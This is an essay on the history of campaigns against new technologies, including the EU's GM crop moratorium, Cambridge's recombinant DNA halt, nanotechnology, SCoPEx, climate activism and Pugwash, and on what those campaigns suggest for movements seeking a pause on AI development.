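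Even GM food in the shops caused little fuss at first. From February 1996, two British supermarket chains sold purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were labelled as GM, were cheaper than ordinary purée, and sold well.

### The events of 1996 and 1997

Three pieces of news then arrived within a year:

- March 1996: the British government announced that the cattle disease BSE had probably killed people. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe.
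- Autumn 1996: the first American GM soya and maize reached European ports. Exporters had mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it.
- February 1997: Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, recalls that the press went from "The World's first" to phrases like "Hitler's dream" within a day.

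Only the imports involved GM food, but BSE had led people to distrust officials who said food was safe. Bonny adds that the French had recently had scandals over asbestos and HIV-contaminated blood. This is a good example of what Kasperson and colleagues called the social amplification of risk.

BSE can't be the whole explanation, though. Britain had by far the most infected cattle, and Greece had found no cases in its own herds, yet by 1999 opposition to GM food was much stronger in Greece than in Britain. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign may have turned Greeks against GM food.

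The lack of labelling on GM soya probably helped campaigners more than the soya's safety record did. Gaskell argues that people cared mainly about food safety and about having no choice in what they ate, and less about the effects on wildlife that some activists emphasised. Bonny describes a 2001 European survey in which 95% of respondents wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food. Campaigners could therefore object both to a feared future harm and to a wrong that was already happening. Even someone who thought GM soya was probably safe could object to eating it unknowingly.

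### National bans and the moratorium

In January 1997 the European Commission approved the Novartis maize for cultivation, although France was the only EU member state that had voted for it. But on 12 February the French prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers grow the maize, against the advice of the government's expert committee. *GMO case in France* (2020) reports that the committee's chairman, the geneticist Axel Kahn, resigned the next day. It also says that the environment minister, Corinne Lepage, who was known for opposing GM crops, influenced Juppé's decision.

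Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize at about the same time. They relied on a clause that let a country restrict an approved product if it had reason to think the product was dangerous. In April, 1.2 million Austrians, over a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. The Commission wanted the bans lifted but couldn't get enough governments to agree.

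Campaigners meanwhile became more confrontational. They blocked ships, occupied Monsanto's offices and tore up test crops. In January 1998 members of a French farmers' union, led by José Bové, spoiled a stock of GM maize seed and then used their trial to attack industrial farming. Supermarkets began to drop GM ingredients that spring, which showed politicians that shoppers were unhappy too.

In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Ministers needed 62 of their 87 votes to approve a crop. The five governments had 30 votes, so the others had only 57.

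Even so, the five had no absolute veto, because the Commission had the legal power to approve a crop when ministers couldn't agree, as it had done with the maize in 1997. The Commission no longer tried to, partly because it was reluctant to overrule angry governments again. The moratorium therefore rested partly on that reluctance, which is why people call it "de facto". A literature review in the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) dates the moratorium's start to 1998 in one place and 1999 in another, and its end to 2004.

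Campaigns against GM crops had a lasting effect in Europe, keeping the crops out of most fields and meals. In 2018 European farmers grew them on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with over 70 million in the United States. But the EU still imports large amounts of GM soya as animal feed.

### How far opinion moved

In this table, the 1996 figures for individual countries come from Charlie Harrison's 2023 study of the GM protests, and the others from Gaskell.

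| | Opposed to GM food, 1996 | Opposed to GM food, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% |
| EU average | 39% | 53% |

Harrison puts Britain's 1999 figure at 51%, a negligible difference. More importantly, these are percentages of what Gaskell calls the "decided public", people whose answers to four questions fitted one of three common patterns. To count as an opponent, someone had to say that GM food was useless, risky and morally unacceptable, and that it should not be encouraged.

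More than half of those surveyed in 1999 fitted none of the patterns. As a share of everyone surveyed, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Most of the change therefore came from people who stopped supporting GM food without becoming firm opponents. This is encouraging for AI campaigners because it suggests that governments may turn against a technology even when most people are not strongly against it.

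Opinion also varied between countries and over time. In 1999, only 25% of the decided public in the Netherlands and 30% in Spain opposed GM food. *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found that opposition in Britain eased after that year. The moratorium, made at a peak of public hostility, lasted until 2004, after that hostility had eased.

### What happened to the field trials

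According to Harrison, field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, partly because activists destroyed crops. The European Commission review has the same two numbers, but they are applications to run trials, and a single application could cover several sites and several years. GMWatch (2002), a group that campaigns against GM crops, copied slightly different figures from a German government institute:

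| Year | Applications |
|---|---|
| 1997 | 250 |
| 1998 | 251 |
| 1999 | 248 |
| 2000 | 145 |
| 2001 | 70 |
| 2002 | 49 |

Both sources show a fall of about 80%. American trials peaked at 1,141 in 2002, so a worldwide loss of interest among companies doesn't explain the fall.

The moratorium is a more likely cause of the decline in applications for field trials than the destruction of crops. Applications held steady through 1999, when activists had been wrecking trials for some time, and fell by two fifths in the year after the five governments' declaration. Few companies would pay to test a crop they might never be allowed to sell. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that a survey for the Commission also attributed the decline mainly to the unclear legal situation, although only about 22% of respondents gave it as their main reason for cancelling projects.

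Destroying trials did have some effect. The European Commission review says that vandals ended many trials, and that small firms may have found the losses harder to afford than large firms did. Harrison cites a British wheat trial that needed £180,000 of extra security, but it took place in 2012, a decade after the collapse.

Applications recovered to 111 in 2007 and then dwindled. Testbiotech (2026), a German institute critical of genetic engineering, says companies now submit very few applications for conventional GM crops. It also counts about 100 trials of gene-edited plants, a newer kind, in the EU and Britain since 2016.

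### Why the United States was different

American farmers took up GM crops quickly. Around the time of the European moratorium, more than half of American soya and over 70% of cotton came from GM seed, according to *More than a Food Fight* in Issues in Science and Technology.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro compare campaigns against GM crops in Europe and the United States. They argue that activists' ideas and commitment mattered, but so did the opportunities that industry and government gave them. European campaigners faced food companies that worried about their reputations and a political system with many points of access. American campaigners faced a government that had decided early to promote biotechnology. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that most GM foods would need neither special approval nor a label.

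American opponents could still go to court, and lawsuits by the activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies helped delay the first authorised outdoor test of a GM bacterium until 1987. But a lawsuit over one test didn't stop other companies, whereas a few European governments could delay every new crop at once.

Allied parties also helped in Europe. Greens joined the French government in 1997 and the German one in 1998. But of the five governments behind the moratorium, only those of France and Italy included Greens. Support from Greens was therefore useful but not essential, since ministers from other parties were also willing to back the moratorium.

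The lack of consumer benefit explains less of the difference between the continents, because weedkiller-resistant soya did nothing for American shoppers either. But it helps explain why Europeans rejected some uses of genetic engineering and accepted others. In 1999, 53% of those with an opinion opposed GM food, but only 13% opposed using GM bacteria to make medicines. Gaskell found that people would tolerate risks from technologies they considered useful. Millions of people find chatbots useful, so groups campaigning on AI can't expect the public to give it up as easily as Europeans gave up GM tomatoes. A pause, however, would let people keep the models they already use.

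The United States had its own triggering event in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Manufacturers recalled hundreds of products, and some people reported allergic reactions, though government tests found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. StarLink disappeared from the market, but American farmers kept planting other GM crops.

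### Harrison's lessons for AI

Harrison asked whether protests could pause American AI development within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, surveyed six historians and spent another ten hours on research about social movements. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests. In a companion piece he estimated that protest had raised the chance of the European moratorium on GM crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is an informed guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened in Europe without the protests.

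He found several reasons for hope. Many people already worried about AI. Small, well-timed protests had attracted a lot of coverage, as anti-GM stunts had. He found no anti-GM demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Activists had also defeated an industry that he thought spent more on lobbying than AI companies did.

His main reason for doubt was that no party in power supported a pause. He concluded that this outweighed his reasons for optimism, at least in the short run. He also warned that GM crops never had much geopolitical importance, and that European countries could restrict them without a treaty.

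Some of what he assumed in 2023 about the size of the AI lobby is now out of date. American biotech companies had spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and he doubted that AI companies were matching that rate, though he expected this might change. Election spending isn't the same as lobbying, but in 2026 the industry-funded group Leading the Future spent more to defeat a single candidate, Alex Bores, than the $5 million Monsanto had spent on a European advertising campaign.

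Harrison also thought AI companies were fairly safe from consumer pressure because they weren't seeking short-term profit. OpenAI had lost about $540 million in 2022. By August 2026, Reuters was reporting, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year, and the company has since sold shares to the public. Such companies have more to lose from unhappy customers and more to spend on avoiding regulation.

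His point about politics has held up better. AI became an issue in the 2026 midterms, but PauseAI still has no equivalent of the five European governments that moved to block new approvals of genetically modified crops in 1999.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

The first public fight over genetic engineering took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for moderately hazardous work with recombinant DNA, meaning DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. Some of the university's biologists, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease.

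The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long enjoyed fighting Harvard and took up their cause. After packed hearings that summer, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended it. It also set up a review board of local residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse, an engineer and a businessman.

The board met for about four months and heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal government required. The council made these safeguards law in February. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, helped in part by rules that companies could understand.

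Pull the Plug could cite this as proof that ordinary people can judge a technical question if they have enough time. But a citizens' assembly on AI might do what the Cambridge board did and approve the work with conditions. Scientists could also easily escape the halt by moving, as the biologist Tom Maniatis did when he took his gene-cloning work from Harvard to California.

### Nanotechnology

Many experts expected nanotechnology, which involves engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, to meet the same kind of opposition as GM food. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM crops, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials in the early 2000s. Newspapers warned of "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of tiny self-copying machines that would consume the planet. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering took the possible health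 effects of nanoparticles seriously in a 2004 report.

The public barely reacted to nanotechnology. In 2009 Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys, mostly from North America and Europe, and found that about half of respondents knew nothing about it. Those who thought its benefits would exceed its risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by about three to one.

Nanotechnology even had an apparent accident in 2006, when about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. Investigators found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, but the incident could still have affected opinion of nanotechnology, just as BSE had changed opinion of GM crops despite having nothing to do with them.

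Opponents of nanotechnology had very little to block, because the term covers thousands of unrelated products, from sunscreen to computer chips, and most of them needed no specific approval. Users could often see a benefit, such as sunscreen that didn't leave white marks. Campaigners won some regulation, including an EU rule that cosmetics must label nano-sized ingredients from 2013, but no moratorium.

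### Harvard's geoengineering experiment

SCoPEx was a Harvard plan to study whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A balloon would eventually have released up to about two kilograms of material, mainly chalk dust, some 20 kilometres up. The first flight, planned for northern Sweden in 2021, would have tested only the equipment.

In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, and three environmental groups wrote to oppose the test flight. They objected that geoengineering could have catastrophic consequences and would weaken the case for cutting emissions, and that nobody had consulted the Saami. They didn't claim that the flight itself was dangerous. The story was easy for journalists to tell, because it set an Indigenous people against a rich American university with money from Bill Gates.

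Within weeks of the letter, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew and Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight. Harrison estimates that protest made a difference of 30 to 60 percentage points to the outcome. The timing makes the letter's effect on the Swedish flight fairly clear, but the project continued for three more years, and other reasons may have contributed to its end.

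The Harvard team, which had a public advisory committee, was the most cautious in the field and also the easiest to stop. Stopping it did not end work elsewhere. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, has released small amounts of sulphur from balloons. In 2025 the geoengineering company Stardust raised $60 million, and a British government agency announced funding for outdoor experiments.

### What separates success from failure

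| | Who objected | What they could block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in the EU | Environmentalists, farmers, consumer groups, then governments | Approval of new crops | No new approvals for about five years |
| GM crops in the US | Environmental and consumer groups | Individual tests, in court | Delays, then rapid adoption |
| Recombinant DNA | A mayor and some Harvard biologists | Experiments inside one city | Seven-month halt, then extra safeguards |
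| Nanotechnology | ETC Group and a few allies | Almost nothing | Some labelling |
| SCoPEx | Saami Council, environmental groups | A flight that needed a Swedish host | Postponed, then cancelled |

In all five cases people objected before anyone had shown serious harm, so proof of harm can't explain the different results. The size of the protests doesn't explain them either, since four organisations stopped the Swedish flight with a letter. Triggering events helped in Europe, but campaigners in Cambridge and Sweden got results without one, and the StarLink and Magic Nano incidents had little effect.

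The most successful opponents were those who could get someone to withhold permission. A new GM crop needed official approval before it could be sold in Europe, so a few reluctant governments could block it by doing nothing. The Swedish Space Corporation only had to decline to launch a balloon. Opponents of nanotechnology would have had to persuade legislators to pass new restrictions, which is much harder. Five cases are far from proof, but the pattern also fits the record of campaigns against data centres, which usually need planning permission or a grid connection.

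Training a more capable AI model in the United States generally needs no permission. Pause groups therefore start with no approval to block, like the ETC Group and unlike the Danish environment minister. A law requiring companies to get a licence before large training runs would give later campaigners licences to block, though it would not itself be a pause.

Partial victories also helped opponents of GM crops more than they would help a campaign against AI. Europe could keep GM maize out of its own fields whatever American farmers did. A country that stopped training AI models would still be exposed if a company elsewhere lost control of one. If the work moved elsewhere, as gene cloning moved to California and geoengineering to start-ups, that would count as a failure for a campaign that aims to prevent a catastrophe anywhere.

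### Does it matter that GM opponents were largely wrong?

GM opponents seem to have been wrong about the risk that worried the public most. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The European Commission had already reported in 2004 that field trials had given no sign of any risk, according to *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004), a news item reposted by the GM-critical site GMWatch.

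Some of their complaints were not about health. British farm trials found in 2003 that two of three weedkiller-resistant crops left less food for wildlife because farmers killed the weeds so effectively. People also disliked the power of companies like Monsanto. Lancaster University (2002) describes a study that concluded that most companies, officials and campaigners misunderstood why the public was uneasy. Still, 56% of Europeans in the 2001 survey thought GM food was dangerous, so a mistaken belief about health surely helped the campaign succeed.

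The moratorium is therefore evidence about what leads governments to act, but not about how well they detect danger. Europeans ate beef throughout the years when BSE was spreading, then rejected GM soya that was probably harmless. Pause groups may be right about AI, but the success or failure of their campaigns wouldn't show whether they are.

This is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners, because if governments could block a technology without proof of harm, the lack of a catastrophe doesn't rule out a pause on AI. But Leicht's worry that a government may satisfy the public without addressing the danger applies here too. The EU kept GM crops out of its fields but imported GM soya to feed its pigs, so any environmental harm from growing these crops would have moved to Brazil and Argentina.

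Juppé overruled a committee of scientists who thought the maize was safe, and many voters were glad that he did. Pause groups, by contrast, need politicians to believe scientists who say that AI is dangerous. A government that feels free to ignore experts' reassurances can just as easily ignore these scientists.

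## Early climate activism

The first climate campaigners also needed politicians to believe scientists about a danger the public couldn't see. In the 1980s, nobody could reliably feel the planet warming, and forecasts of the damage came from computer models. The climate campaign is the longest-running one about a risk that people first learned of through scientists' forecasts.

### The expert phase

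When James Hansen told senators in June 1988 that global warming had begun, many other climate scientists thought he was claiming too much. A few rebuked him publicly, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. Politicians still reacted quickly. DeSmog's *James Hansen* (2014) reports that members of Congress had introduced more than 30 climate-related bills by the end of the year. The United Nations also set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to review the science.

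Environmental groups had been slower. Nulman's *Climate change movements in the Global North* describes how most of them set the issue aside in the 1980s because it was vast, technical and slow to do harm. Friends of the Earth in the United States found it too insubstantial to rally older activists. The Sierra Club wanted clear problems that regulation could solve. Rafe Pomerance, one of the first campaigners to take the issue to policymakers, left Friends of the Earth because he couldn't get it to make climate a priority.

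In 1989, 63 groups from 22 countries formed the Climate Action Network to lobby at the UN talks. Delegates wanted to speak to them because the science was complicated and the groups understood it. The network's daily newsletter became the most widely read source on the negotiations. But governments didn't adopt the treaty drafts that campaigners wrote, and the American and British delegations rejected the rapid cuts they wanted. The 1992 treaty set no binding limits on emissions. Campaigners' expertise gave them access to delegates, but it didn't give governments a reason to accept the cost of what they asked for.

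### The defeat of 2010

The American groups' biggest attempt to pass a law was a cap-and-trade bill. The government would have limited total emissions, issued permits adding up to that limit, and let companies buy and sell them. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. It then needed 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on it without holding a vote.

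In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the bill's supporters had too little organised support outside Washington. They relied mainly on a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, which negotiated the details in private. The companies could help write a favourable bill while belonging to business associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions.

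The public's only role was to watch advertisements. One campaign spent about $50 million on a general message about jobs, pollution and security, but only 24% of Americans said in a May 2009 poll that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents called it "cap and tax" and said it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

Skocpol contrasts this with the campaign for Barack Obama's health reform, which had a national network of unions and community groups. In January 2010 the Democrats lost the seat that gave them 60 votes in the Senate. The network kept pressing members of Congress to pass the reform, and it became law in March.

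The comparison is limited evidence. The Senate passed the health bill without Republican votes before the Democrats lost that seat. The climate bill had passed only the House, and it needed Republican senators because Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it. A network that was good at pressing Democrats might not have won over any Republicans.

There are several rival explanations:

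- **The recession.** Voters cared more about jobs than about the climate in 2009. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession.
- **Obama.** Many environmentalists said he should have done more. Skocpol heard the same complaint, in almost the same words, from the health reformers, who won.
- **Lobbying.** Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose from it. They calculated that lobbying cut its chance of passing from 55% to 42%, as the University of Chicago's *Lessons Learned from the Last Major U.S. Climate Bill* reports.
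- **Senate rules and luck.** In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, David Roberts says the bill would have passed without the 60-vote rule, or if the recession had come at another time, and everyone would then have praised the insiders' strategy.

The lobbying estimate depends on a model of how lobbying works, but even if it is right, the bill would have had little better than an even chance of passing if no company had lobbied. Some supporters insist that the Senate had 51 votes and could have avoided the 60-vote rule. In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, Skocpol answers that over two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule that out.

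Skocpol and Roberts both put most weight on the Republican Party's move to the right. On that view, better organising might have helped but probably wouldn't have been enough. Roberts also thinks campaigners mistook poll majorities for supporters who would turn up at a meeting.

### Keystone XL

After 2010, many American activists looked for a physical project to oppose and chose Keystone XL, a planned pipeline for carrying oil from Canada's tar sands into the United States. Because the pipeline crossed the border, it needed a presidential permit, so the president alone could block it. In August 2011 police arrested over 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House. Nebraska ranchers who feared for their land and water joined the opposition.

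Obama refused the Keystone XL pipeline a permit in 2015. Donald Trump granted it, Joe Biden revoked it on his first day in office in 2021, and the company abandoned the project that June. Obama would probably have approved the pipeline if there had been no protests. In 2010 Hillary Clinton, whose department was reviewing it, had said she was inclined to approve it. But oil prices had also halved by 2015, which made it easier to refuse.

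It's much harder to show that the victory kept oil in the ground. Canadian production kept growing, and the oil travelled by train and through other pipelines. Campaigners also claim a wider effect. In the Sierra Club's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act*, the writer Bill McKibben, who led the Keystone protests, says that such fights gradually shifted opinion and made the 2022 climate law possible. That may be true, but nobody has measured the effect, and Republicans repealed much of the law in 2025.

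### Divestment

McKibben's group 350.org also spread a campaign begun by American students to make universities, churches and pension funds sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. By 2023 campaigners counted about 1,600 institutions that had made some commitment, with assets of around $40 trillion. That figure covers everything the institutions own, so a university with a $1 billion endowment and 3% of it in oil companies adds $1 billion to the total when it sells $30 million of shares.

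Selling an oil company's shares doesn't take money from the company, because someone else buys them. In 2013 Atif Ansar and colleagues at Oxford concluded that the direct financial effect of divestment was likely to be small and that the stigma might matter more. Shell later told its investors that divestment could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price, though companies have legal reasons to list every possible risk.

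Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman found a different effect when they analysed American news coverage from 2011 to 2015. Divestment gained limited ground in the debate, but less radical ideas that had been marginal, such as a carbon tax, got more attention as the campaign spread. This is evidence that a radical demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. However, the study covered only what journalists wrote, and Congress never passed a carbon tax.

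### The school strikes

In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, began missing school to sit outside the Swedish parliament. On a single day the following March, organisers counted over a million strikers worldwide.

The strikers described an expected harm as a wrong that was already being done to them. They said that adults were stealing their future and that they were too young to vote against it. People in power would benefit from burning fossil fuels and die before the worst of the damage, so the strikers could name them as the culprits and young people as the victims.

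The best evidence that the strikes had an effect comes from Germany, where Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile phone data to estimate how many people from each area took part in 2019. The Green vote rose more in areas with higher participation, even after they tried to account for places where Green support would have risen anyway. This seems to be partly because children changed their parents' minds.

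Young Germans, including a leader of the strikes, also won a case in the constitutional court in 2021. The judges held that the country's climate law left too many of the emissions cuts until after 2030, when making them would severely restrict the complainants' freedom. Parliament then moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Courts rarely treat a future loss as a present injury, as this one did, but the strikes may have had little to do with the ruling.

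AI campaigners could borrow only part of this argument. Those who expect a catastrophe within ten years think it would kill company directors as well as other people's children, so it is harder to say that one generation is sacrificing another.

### How Americans divided by party

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* has figures on the cause of global warming going back to 2001. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report a similar series from the Pew Research Center:

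| Share who say humans are the main cause | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Gallup, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| Pew, 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
| Pew, 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 points |

Pew's figures are lower partly because people could also say that they weren't sure or that there was no solid evidence of warming.

Politicians divided over the environment before the public did. Skocpol used the scores from 0 to 100 that an environmental group gives members of Congress for their votes. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 by 2000. Over the same period, ordinary Democrats and Republicans moved apart much less on environmental spending.

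One explanation for the division is industry money. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 and spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and politicians. Conservative think tanks questioned the science, and 130 of 141 sceptical books on the environment published between 1972 and 2005 had links to such think tanks. Industry money surely mattered, but oil companies had not strongly favoured Republicans before, and the division kept growing after the coalition disbanded in 2001.

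Voters may also have taken their views from politicians. Robert Brulle and colleagues measured public concern about climate change every three months from 2002 to 2010. Politicians' statements and votes predicted changes in concern better than anything else, while extreme weather and scientific news had no significant effect. Politicians follow voters too, but the early split in Congress suggests that politicians mostly led on this issue.

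AI Impacts, a research group that studies risks from AI, blames the partisan split over climate change on the alliances that each side chose. Environmentalists worked closely with Al Gore and never seriously looked for an equally prominent Republican. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the Clinton administration's 1997 campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty. Overall support for action hadn't changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans away from it.

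The allies also shaped the policies. Clinton's failed 1993 energy tax applied to nuclear and hydroelectric power, which produce almost no carbon dioxide, but exempted wind and solar. This resembles the capture that Leicht fears for an AI safety movement.

### Did the movement cause the division?

A mass movement can't have started the split in Congress, because climate campaigners in the 1990s were still mainly lobbyists and experts. Even London had no large climate rally until December 2005, when one drew about 10,000 people.

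Protest may have widened the partisan gap later. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal about climate change averaged 15% from 2009 to 2016 and fell to 6% in 2026. But Republicans' answers to Pew's question about the causes of climate change barely changed during the decade of the school strikes, and the gap grew because more Democrats blamed humans. Trump's presidencies came in the same decade, so the effect of protest can't be isolated from either trend.

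Britain shows that a movement can grow without dividing the parties. In 2008, after a large public campaign, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously. Oxfam's *How did we get here?* credits the vote partly to parties that wanted to improve their image. The agreement between the parties had broken down by 2025, when the Conservatives promised to repeal the act.

AI groups have drawn different lessons from this history. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his movement must avoid the polarisation of climate politics "at all costs", and wants messages that appeal to both parties. Cathy Rogers thinks the climate movement did well because groups with very different tactics shared one goal. Others would rather not involve the public, in case the issue becomes partisan.

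The climate record doesn't support keeping the public out, since American politicians divided over climate change while the public was hardly involved. It gives more support to de Simone, because the choice of allies seems to have mattered early on. There may not be much time to choose allies on AI. In September 2026 Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. That gap is about as large as the one Gallup found in 2001 over the causes of climate change, though the two polls asked different questions.

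### From forecast to experience

People no longer know climate change only from models. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 61% of Americans said its effects had already begun, and 45% expected it to threaten their way of life in their lifetimes, up from 25% in 1997. Thunberg began her strike just after a summer of record heat and forest fires in Sweden.

Recent campaigns draw on this experience. Shreedhar and colleagues tested Extinction Rebellion's adverts and found that a picture of flooding with a blunt call to act did better than any other combination of picture and message. AI campaign groups have no equivalent picture of loss of control.

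But experience hasn't settled the argument. Democrats and Republicans live through much the same weather, yet Kennedy and Pula found that 68% of Democrats and only 22% of Republicans thought climate change was harming Americans a great deal or quite a bit. Skocpol doubts that storms persuade people who don't already believe in global warming. AI incidents may be even easier to explain away, since fewer people will see them firsthand.

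Findings from before about 2005 are therefore better evidence about speculative risks than findings from the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion or the research on psychological distance. Pause groups can learn a good deal about lobbying and party politics from those years, which most resemble the present for AI, but almost nothing about mass protest, because hardly anyone marched about the climate then.

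## Scientists as advocates, from Pugwash to AI researchers

Climate scientists got politicians' attention years before many people marched about the climate. Physicists had already done the same with nuclear weapons, using three methods. Some talked privately with officials and with colleagues on the other side of the Cold War, some checked the government's technical claims, and some tried to alarm the public. Each method needs something different from the scientists and from the government they hope to influence, so success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

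### Epistemic communities

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
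- standards for judging evidence
- a set of problems that they want policy to solve.

Haas thinks these networks matter most when officials are uncertain. A minister who knows little about the ozone layer can't work out what her country should want from a treaty about it, so she asks specialists. Their advice affects her goals as well as her methods. If some of the specialists then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, their views can continue to influence policy after she leaves office.

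Members of a social movement usually share values and a goal, but they don't need shared standards of evidence, and they rely more on numbers or disruption than on advice. Haas also expected an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes. That seems generous to experts, who can be as attached to a theory as anyone else.

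Haas acknowledges that the theory has limits. Powerful states can ignore experts, and one study in the special issue concluded that experts could agree on post-war economic policy only in areas removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes later research for looking mostly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. This creates the same problem as studying only the rallies of winning campaigns, because few historians write about experts whom everyone ignored.

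### The atomic scientists of 1945 and 1946

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic research and imposed long prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. Scientists who had worked on the bomb in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to oppose it. Few had lobbied before. They briefed senators and journalists, gave public talks, and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described in their 1946 book *One World or None* what a similar bomb would do to Manhattan.

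The atomic scientists won much of what they wanted at home. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave control to a civilian commission, although senators added a military liaison committee and kept strict rules on secrecy. But many of the scientists cared more about international control, which would have stopped countries from building bombs on their own. The United States took a plan for this to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Public alarm helped to win the domestic law, which Congress could pass by itself, but failed to win international control because that needed Soviet consent. A treaty to pause AI development would also need the consent of rival countries.

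The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the scientists' appeals to fear may even have helped the arms race. Someone who learns to fear an atomic attack can conclude that no country should have the bomb, or that America should have more bombs than anyone else. A voter who comes to fear superintelligence could similarly decide that America must build it before China does.

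### Pugwash and the private channel

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto about the danger of nuclear war, which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Russell meant it for the public, but its main result was a series of private meetings that has continued ever since. The first, in 1957, brought 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to the Canadian village of Pugwash. Participants come as individuals and talk off the record. Many of the early ones also advised their governments, so they could take ideas home without anyone having made an official offer.

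The talks on a nuclear test ban show how this could help. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors, whom Soviet leaders regarded as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic recording stations, soon called "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspections. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December and offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's government wanted more, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

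Matthew Evangelista, who drew on Soviet archives for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argues that these contacts influenced Soviet policy. He also found that scientists had trouble reaching the few men who ran the Soviet Union, but a leader they convinced could act quickly. American officials were easier to meet but much less able to change policy. If the Chinese government resembles the Soviet one in this respect, a few well-placed Chinese scientists could do more to bring about a pause than any march in Beijing, which the authorities would be unlikely to allow.

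Protest mattered to the test ban too, but at a different stage. Knopf (2018) says in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that Dwight Eisenhower was not instinctively attracted to a halt in testing, and that American and foreign protests pushed it to the top of his government's agenda. Knopf found that protesters had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. Other people had to work out how to verify a ban.

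The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the other case people often cite. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American scientists and strategists developed the argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues heard it at Pugwash and similar meetings. It didn't persuade the Soviet government at first. When the American defence secretary put it to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Five years later his government signed the treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites.

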